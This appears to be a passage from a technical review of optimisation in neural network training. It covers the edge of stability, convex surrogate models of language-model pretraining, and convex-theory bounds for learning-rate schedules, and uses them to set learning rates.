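Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening, β is the strength of the restoring force, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Noise keeps the oscillation going even below the limit, so the restoring force balances progressive sharpening at a sharpness below the limit. Cutting the batch size to a quarter roughly quadruples σ², and therefore the gap, if α and β stay the same. With a full batch, the noise and the gap are both zero.

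Cai and colleagues tested the stability of language model training by simulation, because noise and adaptive optimisers make the 2/η threshold unreliable. At each checkpoint they built a quadratic model of the loss and added a penalty just strong enough to cancel its negative curvature. They then trained on this quadratic at several learning rates. In one example, training was stable at the run's actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

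They found the same closeness to the limit at many of more than 3,000 checkpoints. It disappeared when the batch was small or the learning rate had decayed far enough. A peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the quadratic's limit, made the final loss worse.

Some of this carries over to Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each weight matrix's update across directions. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon without momentum on language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A suitably redefined sharpness still levels off, but it no longer determines whether successive updates reverse direction. In some experiments, raising the learning rate at a checkpoint increased the loss at first but lowered it by the end of training.

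### Pretraining as a chain of convex problems

Meterez and colleagues asked how long a convex model of the loss can replace the real one. They trained a language model with 150 million non-embedding parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they repeated the next 10% of training on a simplified loss, with the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. They then put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss.

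They used two simplified models, both convex in the weights. The linearised model replaces the network's outputs with their tangent approximation at the checkpoint but keeps the cross-entropy loss. This is the approximation from the theory of lazy training, except that they renew it during the run instead of making it once at the start. The quadratic model also replaces the cross-entropy with a quadratic.

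The table gives the percentage of the whole run for which each model predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The maximum is 10, because each test lasted for 10% of the run.

| Sequences per batch | Model | From 10% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
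| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Early in training, both models fail almost immediately, possibly because the weights still have far to go and a tangent approximation is less accurate over longer distances. In the toy example, linearising the network at (0.5, 0.5) predicts that weights of (1.25, 1.25) will fit the target, but the true loss there is 0.32. Linearising at (0.9, 0.9) predicts weights of about (1.006, 1.006), where the true loss is only 0.0001.

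The learning rate schedule probably helps too. These runs used cosine decay, which lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak, so late steps were short. In runs with a constant learning rate, the models tracked the true loss very poorly, even though Meterez and colleagues averaged the weights over recent steps to reduce the noise.

The quadratic model is convex because it keeps the Gauss–Newton matrix and drops the residual term, the only source of negative curvature. Late in training, it can predict the loss for a while without negative curvature, which the real loss may still have. Each prediction needs a checkpoint from the real, non-convex run, so the chain of models can't predict a whole run from its beginning.

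Meterez and colleagues ran a second stability test on the same quadratic model, this time varying both the learning rate and the batch size. Each ranged from a quarter to four times its original value where possible, and they ran every combination with ten random orderings of the data. They froze Adam's scaling of the gradients and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

With batches of 1 or 64 sequences, doubling the learning rate and halving the batch size had similar effects on stability. With batches of 1,024 sequences, training became unstable above a certain learning rate, and the batch size made little difference. This matches the theory for quadratics, in which instability from batch noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, while instability from overshooting in steep directions depends on the learning rate alone.

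Meterez and colleagues found that most of the training they tested took place within a factor of two of the stability limit, and that halving the learning rate always made the quadratic model stable. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that small batches train away from the edge of stability. Meterez and colleagues point out that the earlier simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which at small batch sizes covers too few tokens for the instability to appear.

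The new test leaves out the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Without this filter, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike, because the frozen scaling couldn't adapt to rarely used tokens and hidden units. All these results come from one architecture and one model size, using Adam.

### A bound for learning-rate schedules

The quadratic models provide little guidance on choosing a learning-rate schedule, which specifies how the learning rate changes over a run. The cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay schedule briefly raises the rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown.

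Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared such schedules with a bound that Defazio and co-authors had published in 2023. The bound covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a convex loss, which need not be smooth. Let η_k be the learning rate at step k, R_k the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T, and Q_k the sum of their squares. If the gradients have a mean squared length of at most G², the expected loss after the last step exceeds the loss at any chosen point θ* by at most

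D²/(2R₁) + G²Q₁/(2R₁) + (G²/2) Σ η_kQ_k/(R_kR_{k+1})

where k runs from 1 to T − 1 and D is the distance from the initial weights to θ*.

The first term accounts for the distance to θ*, and it shrinks as the learning rates add up. The second accounts for noise and overshooting, and it grows with the size of the steps. The first two terms alone bound the loss at an average of all the weights visited. The third accounts for using the last weights instead of that average. A step adds a lot to the third term if its learning rate is large compared with the sum of the learning rates that follow, because little training is left to correct its error.

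With a constant learning rate, the third term grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this logarithm because the learning rate shrinks along with the number of remaining steps. For example, the slope of the loss |w| is always 1 or −1, so with a constant learning rate of 0.1 the weight can jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. It gets closer to zero only if the learning rate falls.

The next table compares schedules over 100,000 steps without warmup. It uses the formula of Schaipp and colleagues for the constant schedule and the formulas in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) for the others.

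| Schedule | Best bound, as a multiple of DG/√T | Best peak learning rate, as a multiple of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.62 | 0.28 |
| Constant, with cooldown over the last 20% | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Cosine | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay throughout | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The bound therefore predicts that a short cooldown gains almost as much as decaying the learning rate from the start, and that a cosine schedule needs about twice the peak learning rate of a schedule with a 20% cooldown. Both predictions match what people had found by trial and error on language models. The bound also drops suddenly when the cooldown begins, as the validation loss of real models does.

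Schaipp and colleagues reproduce the drop in loss during the cooldown on a convex problem with two weights, so the drop alone is no evidence of complicated geometry. Other researchers had explained it by the geometry of the loss, for instance as a move into a new basin or down the side of a valley. The bound shows a clear drop only if the gradients don't shrink to zero. Full-batch training that fits its data exactly with MSE may therefore gain little from a cooldown, while training with noisy batches should gain more.

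### Using the bound to set learning rates

Schaipp and colleagues used the bound in two practical tests on language models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. In the first, they had tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps and wanted to extend training to 100,000 or 200,000 steps while reusing the constant-learning-rate part of the short run. Based on the bound, they multiplied the learning rate for the added steps by 0.525 or 0.375. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. The unadjusted runs would have needed about 6% and 7.25% more training to reach the same loss.

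The second test changed the schedule. The bound predicts that the best learning rate for linear decay is about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown. This was almost exactly right on the smaller model, so no new search was needed. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. These gains are small, but they required no extra work beyond the calculation.

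Bu and colleagues use the bound to predict the loss during training. They replace D, G and the lowest reachable loss with three constants fitted to the first half of a run, then predict the second half from the schedule. They did this for an image classifier and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, with optimisers including SGD, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and a variant of Muon. After a short initial period, the predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95). They matched sudden drops in the loss, as well as its rises and falls under a cyclic schedule.

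For the loss at the end of training, the formula simplifies. If the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T and the schedule decays suitably, then

final loss ≈ L∞ + C/√T

where L∞ and C are constants to fit. Bu and colleagues checked this in 240 runs of between 100 and 500,000 steps, using GPT-2 models with 0.1, 1 and 7 billion parameters. It held from about 2,500 steps onwards. Fits on short runs predicted runs about 80 times as long, and a learning rate tuned on the smallest model worked for one 70 times as large.

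They also fitted the formula to published results for 15 sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla language models and got an R² of at least 0.978 for each size. Some of these fits are weak evidence. The largest model had results for only three training lengths, and a line with two free constants can easily come close to three points.

If 0.001 is the best peak learning rate for 50,000 steps, the square-root rule gives 0.0005 for 200,000. But Bu and colleagues list earlier studies that fitted the exponent to data instead of fixing it at 0.5, and found values from 0.125 to 0.70. For a run four times as long, those extremes would multiply the learning rate by 0.84 and 0.38. The rule therefore gives a good first guess for a longer run, but if the run is expensive, it is worth checking one or two nearby values too.

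Other work uses the same rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) notes that it seems "unreasonable" to expect a convex worst-case bound to apply to giant neural networks, but fits a curve of this type to the last 75% of a run with a 2-billion-parameter model. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses the 1/√T rule with AdamW and Muon to make the rescaled loss curves of different-sized models coincide.

### What the agreement requires of the loss

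The success of a convex bound doesn't show that the loss is convex, because the proof uses much less than convexity. Write g_t for the gradient that SGD uses at step t. The step changes the squared distance to θ* as follows:

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² = ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η_t g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η_t²‖g_t‖²

This is ordinary algebra and holds for any loss. Convexity enters only when the proof replaces the middle term, on average over batches, by means of the inequality

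L(θ_t) − L(θ*) ≤ ∇L(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*)

Adding up the steps then shows that the first two terms of the bound limit the average excess loss along the path, with each step weighted by its learning rate. The inequality has to hold only when comparing the weights that training visits with θ*.

A function is star-convex if, on the straight line from any point to a chosen minimiser θ*, the graph never rises above the chord. A function is convex if this holds for every pair of points. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) gives a short proof that star-convexity implies the inequality, which takes the chord condition for a small move towards θ*, divides by the size of the move, and lets that size shrink to zero. Bu and colleagues point out that the third term of the bound also needs an inequality of the same form between pairs of points on the path.

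The toy loss satisfies both inequalities on some paths even though it is not convex around them. Starting from (1.1, 1.1), gradient descent with small steps moves along the diagonal to (1, 1). The loss is convex along this segment, so both inequalities hold. At the starting point, however, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. Gradient descent never moves in that direction, so the negative eigenvalue does not affect the bound.

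From (0.5, 0.5), the inequality with θ* = (1, 1) holds along the whole path, but the loss is concave along the first stretch, so the pairwise inequality fails there. A bound of this kind may therefore start to fit only after an initial period. Bu and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks but don't know what causes it there.

Star-convexity can also account for warmup, which the bound for schedules leaves out. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* considers optimisers with steps of fixed length and assumes a limit on curvature that rises with the loss. The best learning rate is then proportional to the excess loss divided by this limit. If the limit grows faster than the loss, the best rate is low at the start, rises as the loss falls, and then declines near the end.

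The fits in real training are even weaker evidence about the shape of the loss than the proof allows. Bu and colleagues "renounce the physical meaning" of D and G, so a good fit doesn't confirm that D is a distance or G a gradient size. Much of the agreement also involves AdamW, whereas the theorem covers plain SGD. Schaipp and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and say they can't explain why the convex theory fits. When a model overfits badly, the forecasts of Bu and colleagues still work for training loss but fail for test loss.

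One could test the inequality directly by saving checkpoints during a run, taking the final weights as θ*, and comparing the two sides using gradients over the whole dataset or a large sample. A checkpoint where the left side is larger shows that the loss isn't convex. If the inequality holds at every step of a full-batch run, the first two terms of the bound limit how far the weighted average of the losses along the path exceeds the final loss. They don't necessarily limit the loss at the averaged weights, because that part of the proof requires convexity itself, and the loss may still be non-convex in directions the run didn't take.

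The language-model results in this section all used cross-entropy, while the MSE experiments concern the edge of stability in small image classifiers. Both losses are convex in the raw outputs, so the same proofs apply to a linearised model. But the gradient of MSE is proportional to the residuals, so a few extreme targets can make G very large. For a regression network, it is therefore safer to rescale the targets first and test the square-root rule on two short runs of different lengths before relying on it for a long one.
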